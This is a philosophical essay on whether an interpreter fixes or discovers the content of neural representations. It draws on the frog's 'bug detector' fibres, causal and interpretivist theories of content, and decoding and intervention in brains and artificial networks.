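# Can an interpreter fix the content of internal neural representations?

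## What it means to read an internal state

A neural representation is a state inside a brain or an artificial neural network that stands for something, such as a face, a direction of motion or the position of a piece on a board. Neuroscientists use the idea to explain how animals see, remember and act, and researchers who study artificial networks have adopted it for the states they find there. Saying that a state represents something means more than saying it has causes. A heart's contraction has causes too, but it is not about anything, as Collier (2018) points out in *Seeing Past Causes*.

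An interpreter, or reader, is a person, method or machine that assigns such a meaning to an internal state. Philosophers disagree about what the reader contributes. Some think the facts about a system already settle what its states stand for, so the reader only has to find out. Others think a state stands for something only because a good enough reader would interpret it that way. The facts may also favour no single reading, in which case two readers could disagree indefinitely without either being wrong. The usual test case is a type of cell in the frog's eye.

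### The frog and the black disk

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded electrical impulses from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve. The nerve contains about half a million fibres, each carrying the output of one retinal cell. The experimenters placed the frog in front of an aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across and used a magnet on the outside to move small objects over the inner surface. They could move an object into a fibre's receptive field (the patch of the visual world to which it responds), stop it there, or remove it. Nearly all the fibres fell into four groups: those that fired at sharp edges, at moving edges, at dimming, and at small dark things with a curved outline (the "convexity detectors").

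A convexity detector fired when an object up to three degrees across passed through its receptive field, and it kept firing if the object stopped inside. When the field was about seven degrees across, a dark square eight degrees on a side produced no response if it entered edge first, but a good one if it entered corner first. Lettvin and colleagues waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers before the eye and got no response. They got an excellent response when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but none when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together. Objects lighter than the background produced almost no response, and the level of illumination hardly mattered. They admitted that they had been tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

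The published recordings from these frog fibres were made with black disks and a black strip, not bugs. The frog's behaviour also does little to settle what the firing means, because a frog will leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, and will starve among food that lies still. Theorists have variously proposed that the firing means that a fly is there, that food is there, or only that something small, dark and moving is there. More than sixty years after the experiment, Piccinini (2022), in *Situated Neural Representations*, found no consensus on how to choose between these readings.

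The *vehicle* is the physical state that does the representing, here a burst of impulses in a fibre. The *content* is what the vehicle is about, and it determines when the vehicle represents correctly and when it doesn't. One can know everything about a vehicle without knowing its content. Piccinini illustrates this with the word "burro", which means butter in Italian and donkey in Spanish. Speakers give the word these meanings, but nobody inside the frog gives the impulses theirs. If somebody did, that inner speaker's own states would need content too.

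A *category of causes* is the set of things or conditions that a reader thinks bring about a given internal state. It depends heavily on what the reader has tried. Haldan Keffer Hartline and Horace Barlow had tested the frog's retina with small spots of light, and they sorted its fibres by whether they fired when a spot came on, went off, or both. Lettvin and colleagues compared the problem to working out the code of a man who watches the clouds and reports them to a weather station. Someone who tested him with flashes of light would never learn his vocabulary. Lettvin and colleagues used a much wider range of stimuli, but it was still a sample. Studying the effect of curvature alone, they noted, would require trying at least every arrangement of three spots moving in a large variety of ways. They chose instead to name the quality that seemed to excite each fibre most.

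*Misrepresentation* occurs when the content does not fit the thing in front of the animal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. The representation's target is the paper, but its content is *cat*. Many philosophers think that a state that could never be wrong in this way would not be a representation. The choice of content determines which of the frog's firings are mistakes.

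| What makes the fibre fire | Content "fly" | Content "food" | Content "small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | correct | correct | correct |
| A small dark edible beetle, moving | wrong | correct | correct |
| A dark pellet that an experimenter moves | wrong | wrong | correct |
| A current from an electrode, with nothing there | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The impulses could be identical in every row, so recordings from the nerve alone cannot show which column to use. The frog can make mistakes even under the last column's reading, "small dark moving thing", so that column cannot be ruled out for making the frog infallible. A frog with damage to the thalamus, a relay region deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs. On that reading, its visual system has misrepresented them.

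### The simplest causal theory

Causes might determine what an internal state represents. On the simplest causal theory of content, states of type R represent things of type C if and only if Cs reliably cause Rs. The theory is attractive because causes are part of the physical world and do not need a mind to assign them. Smoke means fire whether or not anybody sees it, and the rings in a tree stump mean years of growth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* recounts an argument by the philosopher Dennis Stampe about a photograph of one of two identical twins. The photograph resembles both women equally, but it is a picture of Judy and not of Trudy because Judy played the right part in producing it.

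Under the theory, flies belong to the content of the frog's convexity fibre because they reliably cause it to fire. If an experimenter moves a dark pellet of the same size through the receptive field, the fibre also fires, because the pellet meets all the conditions that the 1959 experiments identified. Pellets are therefore a reliable cause as well, so under the theory they belong to the content too, and the firing means "fly or pellet". A pellet is a fly or a pellet, so the firing is correct. The same reasoning applies to any other decoy, so the theory never yields a case of misrepresentation.

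This is the *disjunction problem*, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor brought to prominence in 1984. If both A and B cause a state, it is hard to say why the state means A, with B causing it in error, rather than "A or B". The problem also arises with natural stimuli. Collier describes cells in the toad's brain that fire at worm-shaped objects and set off prey-catching. They also fire at *Eisenia foetida*, a distasteful red earthworm that he does not count as toad prey.

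Describing the content as "small dark moving thing" instead of "fly or pellet" does not rescue the theory, though it may be a perfectly good content for a frog. A current through an electrode also makes the fibre fire reliably, and no natural description covers both a pellet and a current. If the theory counts every reliable cause, the content becomes "small dark moving thing or electrode current", and error is again impossible. The examples that make the theory attractive also leave no room for error. Smoke cannot be false, because if there was no fire, the smoke did not mean fire in the relevant sense.

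An obvious repair is to count only causes that operate under normal conditions. This excludes the electrode, drugs and brain tumours, but not the pellet, which can pass in front of a healthy frog in good light. It is hard to see why pellets would count as abnormal unless one has already decided that the firing is about flies, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. The fly is also only one cause in a chain. It reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image sets off the fibre. Every step is normal, so the repaired theory gives no reason to say that the firing means the fly rather than the image.

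The unwanted causes don't always involve a mistake, either. If a friend's talk about his childhood dog reminds someone of a cat she once had, she has made no error, but her thought is about the cat and not about the talk of dogs that caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no proposal for separating the causes that determine content from those that do not has won common agreement, and that the proposals repeatedly risk presupposing the notion of meaning they set out to explain. Teleosemantics, which ties content to what a state was selected or learned to do, is the best-known attempt to do better. Other philosophers conclude that causes alone cannot determine content, and appeal to the interpreter.

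### Discovering content and constituting it

"An interpreter fixes the content" can mean that the interpreter *discovers* the content, as a navigator fixes a ship's position by finding out where the ship is. It can also mean that the interpreter *constitutes* the content, as a committee fixes the date of a meeting by deciding on it.

If readers discover content, the frog's firing has its content before anyone interprets it, and a reader improves by identifying it correctly more often. Two readers who give the firing incompatible contents cannot both be right, and a reader could pass every test anyone has devised and still be wrong. If good interpretation constitutes content, the firing has no content beyond what good interpretation gives it. A reader then improves by coming closer to the standards of good interpretation, for instance by gathering more evidence and reasoning about it more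 carefully, and a reader who met those standards completely could not be wrong.

It is implausible that actual readers constitute the content of a neural signal by interpreting it. Hartline described certain fibres in the frog in 1938 as firing when a light comes on or goes off, and Lettvin and colleagues described the same fibres in 1959 as detectors of moving edges. If the scientists of the day constituted the content, it changed from lights to edges between those dates even though nothing in the frogs had changed. Philosophers who think interpretation constitutes content therefore appeal to an *ideal interpreter*, an imagined reader who has all the physical facts and makes no errors of reasoning. Interpretivism is the view that to have a content is to be correctly interpretable as having it. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, uses an ideal interpreter to present a conjecture he finds in the work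 of Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, that there is no gap between our best judgements about what a person believes and desires and the truth about it. The conjecture concerns the beliefs and desires of a whole person, so extending it to a single nerve fibre needs a separate argument.

People who think neural contents are there to be discovered can agree with people who think interpretation fixes them that an ideal interpreter would identify them all. They disagree about what explains this. On the first view, the ideal interpreter would say "fly" because the frog's neural firing means fly. On the second, the firing means fly because the ideal interpreter would say so. No experiment on the frog can distinguish the two views, since the interpreter's verdict is the same on both.

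Both positions also tend to assume that there is one correct reading. The philosopher W. V. Quine denied this for human language. He argued that when a speaker says "rabbit", nothing settles which object she is referring to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* stresses that even translators with all the skill and evidence they could want would have no fact to get right. If the same is true of the frog's impulses, greater skill would help an interpreter rule out bad readings only up to a point.

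Scientists who label cells seem to do some of each. The zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert, who studied prey-catching in toads, took the firing of certain cells in the toad's brain to mean "stimulus recognized as prey". In *Eliminate the Middletoad!*, Dennett (1987) asked what justified that wording. He argued that the measured correlation between the firing and the shape and motion of objects limits which labels are reasonable but does not determine a single one. Ewert's choice rested on pragmatic considerations, including whether the toad's usual next action suits the supposed meaning. Collier would keep two labels for such cells, "worm-shaped" to explain how the visual circuit works and "prey" to explain why the toad strikes. These cases make it plausible that a reader's purposes guide the choice of words. They do not establish that the reader constitutes the content, because someone who discovers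 content must also choose words for it, and several descriptions of the same cell may be true.

### Recording, decoding and intervening

The data available to a reader differ a good deal between brains and artificial networks. In a brain, a fine electrode picks up the impulses of one cell or a few neighbouring cells, which researchers usually summarise as a firing rate, the number of impulses per second. To study people without surgery, researchers often use scanners that track blood flow. Active brain tissue draws more oxygen-rich blood, so the signal follows neural activity indirectly. It lags by some seconds and pools the activity of a great many cells.

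An artificial neural network is a calculation that runs through successive layers of simple units. Each unit combines numbers from earlier units and outputs a number called its *activation*. For a given input, the activations of one layer form a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A direction in that space is a pattern of change across many units. Researchers often look for content in directions because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. Anyone with full access to the network can copy out every activation exactly.

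A *decoder* is a procedure that predicts a stimulus, a thought or some other variable from internal activity. To build one for the frog, an experimenter could record from many convexity fibres while flies and other objects go past, and fit a formula that predicts from the firing whether a fly is present. A *probe* is a small decoder that researchers train on the activations of an artificial network. If the predictions hold up on new cases, the activity carries information about the variable. But around a pond where nearly every small dark moving thing is an edible fly, decoders for flies, for food and for small dark moving things would all succeed on the same impulses, so success would not single out one of these variables. It also would not show that the frog uses the information.

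An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an internal state, made to see how it affects later states or behaviour. An experimenter can pass a current through an electrode in a brain, or replace some activations in an artificial network and let the calculation continue. Collier considers a toad whose worm-sensitive cells fire because of an electrode, and he classes the firing as a misrepresentation, since there is no worm. If the toad then snapped at empty air, that would be good evidence that the firing helps to produce the snap, evidence that recording alone cannot supply. But the toad would snap in the same way whether the firing meant "prey" or "worm-shaped thing", so the experiment would not show which it meant.

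Three questions remain, for toads and artificial networks alike. Is the content of an internal state determinate, meaning that the facts settle which reading is correct? When readers and their methods improve, do they get closer to content that was already there, or is the improvement something else? And could anyone in practice fully read a brain or a large network, even if they could inspect every number in it?

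## Arguments that the interpreter settles the content

The classic arguments for giving the interpreter a central role concern people who speak, believe and want things. They do not automatically apply to states inside a brain. A rule such as "assume that the speaker is mostly right" is clearly useful for interpreting a speaker, but it is hard to see how to apply it to a nerve fibre.

### Interpreting a whole person

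Quine imagined a linguist studying a language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but undetached rabbit parts and brief stages in a rabbit's life are present whenever a rabbit is, and pointing does not distinguish them. To ask whether this gavagai is the same one as that, the linguist must first translate the local word for "same". A rival who translates "gavagai" as "rabbit part" can translate that word as "belongs with" and still fit the speaker's answers. Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and do.

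Quine needed a further premise to show that nothing settles the meaning. Byrne identifies it as the view that facts about meaning can depend only on dispositions to behave. If those dispositions fit several translations, there is no further fact about which is right. Byrne adds that the argument doesn't depend on the linguist's ignorance, since it would be unaffected if God took her place. So Quine claimed that translators have nothing to get right beyond the behaviour, not that they create meanings.

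Facts about a speaker's brain would help settle whether she means rabbits only if some brain state were about rabbits and not about rabbit parts, and the same question arises about that state. Philosophers in Quine's tradition exclude a speaker's claim to know from the inside that she means rabbits, because they study meaning from the standpoint of other people, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Even if such claims can settle what people mean, they can't settle what the frog's optic nerve represents, because there is no speaker to consult.

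Davidson used a similar scenario to explain how interpretation can succeed. His "radical interpreter" also begins without understanding the speaker's language. He argues in *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974) that her evidence cannot include detailed information about what the speaker believes and intends, so she has to work out his beliefs and the meanings of his sentences together. Suppose he says "es regnet" while rain is falling. If he believes that it is raining, the sentence probably means that it is raining, but if he believes that it is snowing, the same utterance supports a different translation.

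The interpreter narrows the possible interpretations by applying the *principle of charity*, which means assuming that the speaker is consistent and that most of his beliefs are true, as far as she can judge. She also looks for a manageable set of rules that covers his whole language, so a guess about one sentence affects how she reads many others.

Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about what a speaker means and believes, which is why Byrne counts him as an interpretivist. This position requires charity to be part of what it is to have beliefs at all. If charity were just a good working assumption, like a doctor's assumption that a common illness is likelier than a rare one, it could mislead, and a speaker could have mostly false beliefs that no interpreter would detect, a possibility Davidson rejected. His position also concerns whole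 speakers, because charity applies to a body of beliefs that can support or contradict one another.

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) asked how to derive an imagined man's beliefs, desires and sentence meanings from all the physical facts about him. The man is called Karl, and his beliefs and desires have to be given both as he would express them and as we would. The physical facts include his movements, the light and sound that reach him, the state of every particle in his body, his physical history, and what causes what.

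Lewis proposed six principles to constrain the answer. His version of charity is more forgiving than the crude one, since it assigns Karl the beliefs we would have had with his evidence and training, including the mistaken ones. Another principle requires the interpretation to make Karl rational. If his arm goes up, the beliefs and desires assigned to him should give raising it an expected utility at least as high as any alternative. A third links meaning to honesty. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl should want not to say it unless there is a lion, and should expect his companions to want the same. The other three require that finitely many rules generate the meanings of Karl's sentences, that his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say, and that each belief is the same whether he or we express it.

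Lewis wrote that he was asking how the physical facts determine the mental ones, not how anyone could find the mental facts out. The all-knowing interpreter was "a way of dramatizing our problem". He presupposed that two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believe, and that anything the physical facts leave open is indeterminate. Byrne concludes that Lewis is certainly not an interpretivist. In Lewis's account, the principles settle the content, and the interpreter merely applies them. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis admitted that he had stated the problem too individualistically, as if Karl were the only one of his kind.

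Lewis starts from facts that include facts about Karl's neurons, but the answers are about Karl, not his neurons. Lewis also required the principles to come from common sense rather than specialised scientific findings. Common sense tells us a lot about how beliefs relate to wants and actions, but nothing comparable about firing patterns in the visual cortex. Applying Lewis's method there therefore requires new principles.

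Dennett's early work also deals with whole systems, though not only with people. *Intentional Systems* (1971) examines systems whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs to them. Someone playing against a chess computer can often predict its moves by treating it as a rational opponent that wants to win, while its circuit diagram is of little help. Dennett called this strategy the *intentional stance*. According to the philosopher Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object counts as an intentional system if assuming that it behaves rationally helps to predict what it does. Dennett later made the stronger claim that really believing something is just being a system whose best, most predictive interpretation includes that belief. Byrne reads this as a clear statement of interpretivism.

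The view that an interpreter settles content invites the worry that beliefs are only convenient fictions. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. Taking a chair apart won't reveal its centre of gravity, but claims about where it is can still be true or false. He argues that beliefs are idealised patterns in behaviour, and that someone who ignores these patterns predicts the behaviour less well. Dennett thinks it very unlikely that two rival interpretations would make equally good sense of everything a creature did, but he holds that if they did, no deeper facts would decide between them.

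### From the person to the neuron

Dennett had already developed a concept of the content of neural signals and structures in his 1965 Oxford thesis, *The Mind and the Brain*. He returned to the prospect of reading minds from brains in *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975). According to the idea of "brain writing", the brain stores beliefs as sentences in its own code, so reading a mind would mean breaking that code.

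Someone trying to read a person's beliefs from his brain would need more than a complete list of its physical states. To label one of them "there is milk in the fridge", she would have to know what causes it, how it interacts with states she has already labelled, and what the person does when it is present. If he keeps buying milk and says he has none, she has a reason to change the label. Her reading of the brain would depend on an interpretation of the whole person, and any indeterminacy in that interpretation would also affect her labels.

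Dennett later gave a more modest account of what such labels achieve. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Intuition Pumps quotes by Daniel Dennett* (2013), he compares interpreting a brain structure to commenting on a few lines of code, which would run the same way without the comment. A good comment is "an illuminating label", not a translation of a formula that the brain is using. If neural contents are comments of this kind, they can be helpful or misleading, but there may be no single correct wording.

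### Content as a gloss on the mathematics

In *How to Think about Mental Content*, the philosopher Frances Egan defends a detailed view along these lines for theories that describe parts of the brain as computing something. One of her examples is the neuroscientist David Marr's theory of early vision. In Marr's theory, a filter takes the light intensity at each point of the retinal image and computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian. In effect, it blurs the image with a bell-shaped weighting and measures how the rate of change in brightness is changing. The output passes through zero where brightness changes sharply, which often happens at the edges of objects.

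Egan finds two kinds of content in such a theory. In the *mathematical content*, the filter's inputs and outputs represent numbers, which are the arguments and values of the function it computes. This content does not depend on the surroundings, so the same filter would compute the same function inside an auditory system. The *cognitive content* is the more familiar kind, such as "light intensity" or "edge", which theorists assign to show how computing that function helps an animal see. Egan treats the mathematical function, the procedure for computing it and general facts about the normal environment as the theory proper. She calls the cognitive content an "intentional gloss" on the theory.

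Her account of reaching for an object shows why the mathematics does not supply the gloss. On one theory, the brain plans a movement by representing the positions of the hand and the target as vectors and subtracting one from the other. A sailor who knew where his ship and a buried treasure lay relative to his home port could use the same subtraction to set a course, so nothing in the subtraction itself is about hands or ships.

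Egan also imagines a visual mechanism, Visua, whose states correlate with the edges of objects on Earth. An exact physical duplicate exists on another planet, where light behaves differently and the same states correlate with shadows. A publisher wants one textbook for both markets, and since neither "edge" nor "shadow" fits both planets, the author invents the term "edgedow". The new term is no less scientific than the old one, but readers on Earth find the book hard to use and sales fall. Egan concludes that theorists choose contents partly to suit the questions their audience is asking. She takes the same view of the frog. She adds "fly stage" and "undetached fly part", relatives of Quine's rabbit stages and rabbit parts, to the usual candidates for what the frog represents, and she calls the search for the single correct one something of a fool's errand.

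She holds that a structure has its cognitive content only because the device uses it in a way that helps with the task, so "edge" would be a bad label for a state that played no part in seeing. Her account also allows for error. If the animal takes a shadow for an edge in poor light, the mechanism has misrepresented the shadow, even though it has computed its usual function correctly. This is an error only relative to the task of seeing what is where, which the theorist chose to explain.

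One can reply, as with the labels for the toad's cells, that the publisher was choosing between true descriptions. On Earth, the mechanism's states correlate with edges and also with edgedows, since every edge is an edgedow.

Heemskerk (2025) replies more directly in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*. He accepts Egan's two conditions for admitting content into the theory proper. The first is that scientists must use content to tell one type of state from another, so that a change of content would be a change in the system. The second is that something other than convenience in communication must determine the content. He argues that Chang and Tsao's (2017) study of face recognition in macaques meets both.

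Chang and Tsao marked landmarks by hand on photographs of 200 faces and extracted the 25 dimensions along which the shapes varied most. They used another 25 for appearance, which includes the texture and hue of the skin. Any face then became a list of 50 numbers, and they recorded how individual cells responded to faces generated from random values of these numbers. In their model, each cell multiplies every number by a weight of its own and adds up the results, an operation known as a dot product:

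response = w1 × f1 + w2 × f2 + … + w50 × f50

Chang and Tsao distinguished two groups of cells by what they represented. One group responded mainly to shape and the other mainly to appearance. Heemskerk argues that the cells' mathematical function cannot distinguish the groups, because cells of both kinds compute a dot product. Their location in the brain cannot do so either, because each region contained mostly one kind of cell but also some of the other.

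Egan could answer that the weights differ, so the cells compute different functions. Heemskerk anticipates this and replies that no mathematical principle explains why a cell has the weights it has, and that any explanation must mention shape or appearance. This seems right, but Egan's theory proper already includes facts about which features of the environment go with which internal states, so the two disagree about whether those facts are enough. Heemskerk thinks they are too indiscriminate. For example, faces normally come with hands, but hands play no part in recognising a face.

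He therefore adds two limits that depend on the animal. The cells that feed into a representation must be able to register the feature, and the areas that receive its output must be able to recover it. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times a second for blue, but every neuron downstream responds to any rate above 50 as if it were 50. The animal could not use this signal to tell the colours apart, although an experimenter could do so from the recording. On Heemskerk's account, the difference between green and blue would then not be part of what the signal represents.

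This limit does not depend on anyone's explanatory purposes, which makes it a serious answer to Egan. The evidence that the macaques meet it is less complete. Chang and Tsao mainly showed that researchers could reconstruct any face from the responses of about 200 cells. As Heemskerk acknowledges, it is a hypothesis that the rest of the brain decodes the cells in the same way. He claims only that each cell's content is as determinate as other testable scientific terms, not that each cell has exactly one content. He even agrees with Egan that "face" is a gloss here, because Chang and Tsao did not define the word technically and gave no evidence that the cells encode faces as such. The technical notion of shape remains in dispute. Researchers' choices affect that notion too, since different photographs would have produced different dimensions. But a cell's response to a given face is the same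 whichever dimensions researchers use to describe it.

### Two contents in one population

Hacohen and Vishne argue in *Neural Representations Without Original Content* that recent neuroscience gives the researcher a small part in constituting content. They start from a change in method. Neuroscientists used to treat the single neuron as the basic unit of representation, but many now look at the combined activity of a whole population, which they picture as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron.

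A population can carry information that none of its members carries alone. Hacohen and Vishne illustrate this with two neurons whose firing depends on two features of the world, X and Y:

n1 = X/2 + Y/2

n2 = X/2 − Y/2

Suppose that X is 4 and Y is 2, so that n1 is 3 and n2 is 1. The first neuron would also fire at 3 if X were 6 and Y were 0, so neither feature can be determined from its rate alone. Both can be calculated from the two rates together, because adding the equations gives X = n1 + n2 and subtracting them gives Y = n1 − n2. In the space of the two firing rates, X and Y vary along perpendicular diagonals. Moving from (3, 1) to (4, 2) raises X from 4 to 6 and leaves Y at 2, while moving from (3, 1) to (4, 0) leaves X at 4 and raises Y from 2 to 4. Hacohen and Vishne call such directions *coding dimensions*.

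Their main laboratory example is an experiment by Mante and colleagues (2013), in which two macaques watched flickering red and green dots. On each trial, some of the dots drifted together to the left or right, and one colour could outnumber the other. A cue indicated whether to judge the motion or the colour, and the monkey answered by moving its eyes to one of two targets. The monkeys mostly answered according to the cued feature, although the other feature still had a small influence on their choices.

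Mante and colleagues recorded from more than 1,000 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the monkey brain. Most of these neurons responded to a mixture of motion, colour, cue and choice, but the activity of the population as a whole was much easier to interpret. When the researchers grouped the trials by motion strength, the averaged activity lined up in order along one direction. When they regrouped the same trials by colour, it lined up in order along another direction, roughly at right angles to the first. This happened whichever feature the monkey had to judge. Hacohen and Vishne conclude that the same neural state represents both motion and colour, and they call this *content multiplicity*.

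They then argue that representation is an exclusive relation, as legal marriage is in most countries. A state that represents red is mistaken whenever it responds to something that is not red, so it represents only red. A state could still have a disjunctive content such as "red or moving left", but then it would not represent red, because it would be correct when it responded to a green dot moving left.

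Exclusivity seems to conflict with the monkey experiment, where one state has two contents. Hacohen and Vishne resolve the conflict by making each content relative to something. A man could be married to one woman under the law of country A and to another under the law of country B. Similarly, a population could represent motion relative to one biological function and colour relative to another. They accept that both functions may be natural facts, but they deny that anything in nature singles out one of them. Researchers single one out when they focus on motion or on colour, so their focus helps to constitute each content.

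The last step is doubtful. When it is noon in London, it is evening in Tokyo. Anyone who reports the time has to pick a city, but picking London does not make it noon there. Similarly, a population could represent motion relative to one function and colour relative to another, whether or not anybody attends to either. Hacohen and Vishne answer that considering one function without the other is already a choice. They point out that if countries A and B united, the man would have no valid marriage to either woman. But two countries do not unite merely by existing at the same time, and it is not obvious that two functions unite merely by being in the same brain. Hacohen and Vishne's argument requires content to be relative to all the natural functions at once, and they give no reason to think it must be.

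Another objection is that the monkey experiment involves two vehicles with one content each, not one vehicle with two contents. The sum n1 + n2 and the difference n1 − n2 are different physical quantities, even though both depend on the same two neurons. If each direction in the population is its own vehicle, the sum represents X, the difference represents Y, and the experiment does not threaten exclusivity. Hacohen and Vishne maintain that the vehicle is the population as a whole, because no single neuron tracks either feature. But this shows only that each vehicle involves the whole population, not that there is only one vehicle. A ship's latitude and longitude are likewise two quantities, even though both belong to the same ship.

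Their own treatment of error favours the objection. They note that a population can misrepresent one feature while representing another correctly. Suppose the sum of a state's two values represents X and their difference represents Y. If X is 4 and Y is 2, the state should be (3, 1), but noise moves it to (4, 0). The sum is still 4, which is correct, but the difference is now 4, which is wrong. We can clearly say whether each direction is correct, but not whether the state as a whole is.

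The objection also has a difficulty, because two neurons would represent infinitely many things if every direction counted as a vehicle. In the two-neuron example, any mixture aX + bY equals (a + b)n1 + (a − b)n2, so each mixture has a direction that tracks it as accurately as the diagonals track X and Y. Heemskerk's condition on decoding offers a way to choose among these directions. A neuron that adds its two inputs responds to their sum but not their difference, so the shift from (3, 1) to (4, 0) would not affect it. Such wiring would determine a direction independently of the researcher.

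The experiment by Mante and colleagues does not show that such wiring exists. The monkeys' choices show that both motion and colour affected behaviour, but the directions came from the researchers' analysis of the recordings. A later reanalysis found that information about both features remained accessible along further directions, so the original two were a simplification. Such wiring would also leave some disputes unsettled. When two properties always occur together and drive the same direction, as flies and food nearly always do for a frog, both readings apply to the same vehicle.

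Hacohen and Vishne restrict their conclusion to the representations that neuroscientists speak of, and leave open whether people's thoughts have contents independently of any interpreter. They apply this conclusion to every case within neuroscience because they think the field should have one notion of representation. If the monkey experiment does not require the researcher's focus, they have no basis for extending the conclusion to every case.

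### Actual and ideal interpreters

If actual readers fixed the content of neural representations, that content would change whenever they revised their labels, as the history of the frog's fibres showed. Readers could also never become more skilled. Suppose a researcher finds only motion in her recordings from a monkey's brain on Monday, then regroups the trials on Tuesday and adds colour. On this view, she missed nothing on Monday, and her extra work made her no better at reading the monkey's brain. If a rival laboratory assigned an incompatible content, both would be right, and no experiment could give either a reason to reconsider.

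One could accept this and make all content relative to a reader. Dennett described such a position but, as Byrne notes, did not adopt it. On this view, asking whether someone has a belief is like asking whether someone has style. The view is especially unattractive in science, where researchers think they are correcting mistakes.

Hacohen and Vishne do not go this far, because on their account a feature must actually covary with the population's activity. A researcher who claimed that the monkey's neurons represented musical pitch could therefore be wrong. Only her choice of which feature to focus on cannot be mistaken. But they still have to explain whether the population represented colour before anyone grouped the trials by colour. If it did not, its content depended on the progress of an analysis that made no difference to the monkey. If it did, because a researcher *could* have focused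 on colour, then content depends on possible interpreters rather than actual ones, which brings the account close to one that appeals to an ideal interpreter.

In Byrne's formulation of the ideal version, a person believes something if and only if an appropriately informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to attribute that belief to them. The corresponding claim about a brain is that a state has a content if and only if such an interpreter would assign it. The interpreter's verdict depends on all the relevant facts, which do not change when a researcher learns one of them. A researcher's interpretation can therefore be incomplete or wrong, and a later one can improve on it. If "ideal" refers to an idealised version of human beings as they actually are, a later change in how people interpret one another does not alter the contents of anyone's states.

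This solution requires an account of what makes an interpreter ideal. If the ideal interpreter is defined as whoever gets the content right, the claim is trivially true and explains nothing. Byrne finds two different accounts in the literature. Dennett's interpreter follows the ordinary practice of working out what people think, but with perfect attention and memory and no mistakes about the physical facts. Davidson's starts like a scientist in an unknown country, with data only about which sounds people make in which circumstances. Dennett and Davidson both think the interpreter can succeed without examining anyone's brain.

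Choosing an ideal interpreter is harder for neural states, because there is no ordinary practice of interpreting nerve fibres to idealise. An interpreter who follows Heemskerk and asks what the rest of the frog's brain can recover from the signal might answer "small dark moving thing". One who wants to explain why snapping keeps frogs alive might answer "food". Both could have all the physical facts and reason without error, so their disagreement about content becomes a disagreement about which of them is ideal.

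Interpretivism about belief also faces a circularity problem, because the ideal interpreter's verdicts are themselves beliefs with contents. It therefore presupposes facts about the contents of beliefs, and Byrne denies for this reason that it explains what constitutes those facts. Interpretivism limited to neural states avoids the immediate circle, since it can take people's thoughts for granted. But it then cannot use neural contents to explain how people come to have thoughts, which is one of the main reasons philosophers became interested in neural contents.

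Even a well-specified ideal interpreter may be unnecessary. Byrne imagines a crude theory on which believing that snow is white is just being disposed to produce the words "snow is white". Adding an interpreter who checks for the disposition would contribute nothing. Lewis's interpreter is dispensable in the same way, because the physical facts and the six principles already determine the answer. A genuine interpretivist must hold that no set of principles could replace the interpreter's judgement. That is plausible for whole people, since it is hard to reduce to rules what it would be reasonable for someone to believe. It is less plausible for a cell, if its content depends on what activates it and on what other cells can recover from it.

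Finally, an ideal interpreter need not arrive at a single reading. Where the facts do not decide whether someone has a belief, Byrne's interpreter judges that the matter is indeterminate, and she judges the same of any exact duplicate in the same surroundings. Dennett expected such cases to be rare because of what he called the cryptographer's maxim: anyone who finds one solution to a cipher has generally found the only one. The maxim is reliable for long messages, which rule out nearly every wrong key, and a human life gives an interpreter similarly extensive evidence. The firing of one fibre in a frog is more like a cipher of a few letters, which can have many solutions.

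The interpreter can gather more evidence by considering the rest of the frog, including its wiring, habits and ancestry. Lewis later suggested another restriction, which does not depend on anyone's interests: some properties are more natural than others, and so more eligible for a word to refer to. This could count against "fly stage" and "fly or pellet". It helps much less in choosing between "food" and "small dark moving thing", because neither is a contrived property. If nothing else decides between them, the ideal interpreter will conclude that the content is indeterminate, and an actual interpreter who insisted on either would be mistaken.

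## Arguments that the content is settled without an interpreter

An interpreter would be unnecessary if some rule determined a state's content directly from the physical facts. Since the late 1970s philosophers have proposed several such rules, most of which repair the simple causal theory by counting only some of a state's causes. Eliasmith (2000) points out in *How Neurons Mean* that when someone sees a dog, the causes of her internal state include even the dog's ancestors. A successful rule must also allow for states that misrepresent, and it must be possible to apply the rule without already knowing what the state means.

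### Indication and dependence

Fred Dretske began with the idea of *indication*. In his strict sense, a state indicates a condition if, given suitable background circumstances, the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs. A ringing doorbell indicates that somebody is at the door, as long as only visitors ring doorbells in that neighbourhood. If people started making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels began to ring them, the sound would no longer indicate a visitor.

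A state cannot indicate a condition that does not hold, so Dretske added a function to allow for error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a state represents a condition if evolution or learning recruited the state to indicate that condition and to cause a bodily movement. Error is possible because a state sometimes fails to perform this function. In the frog, the movement is the snap. Eliasmith (2005) writes in *A New Perspective on Representational Problems* that Dretske took the frog's "bug detectors" to represent edible bugs.

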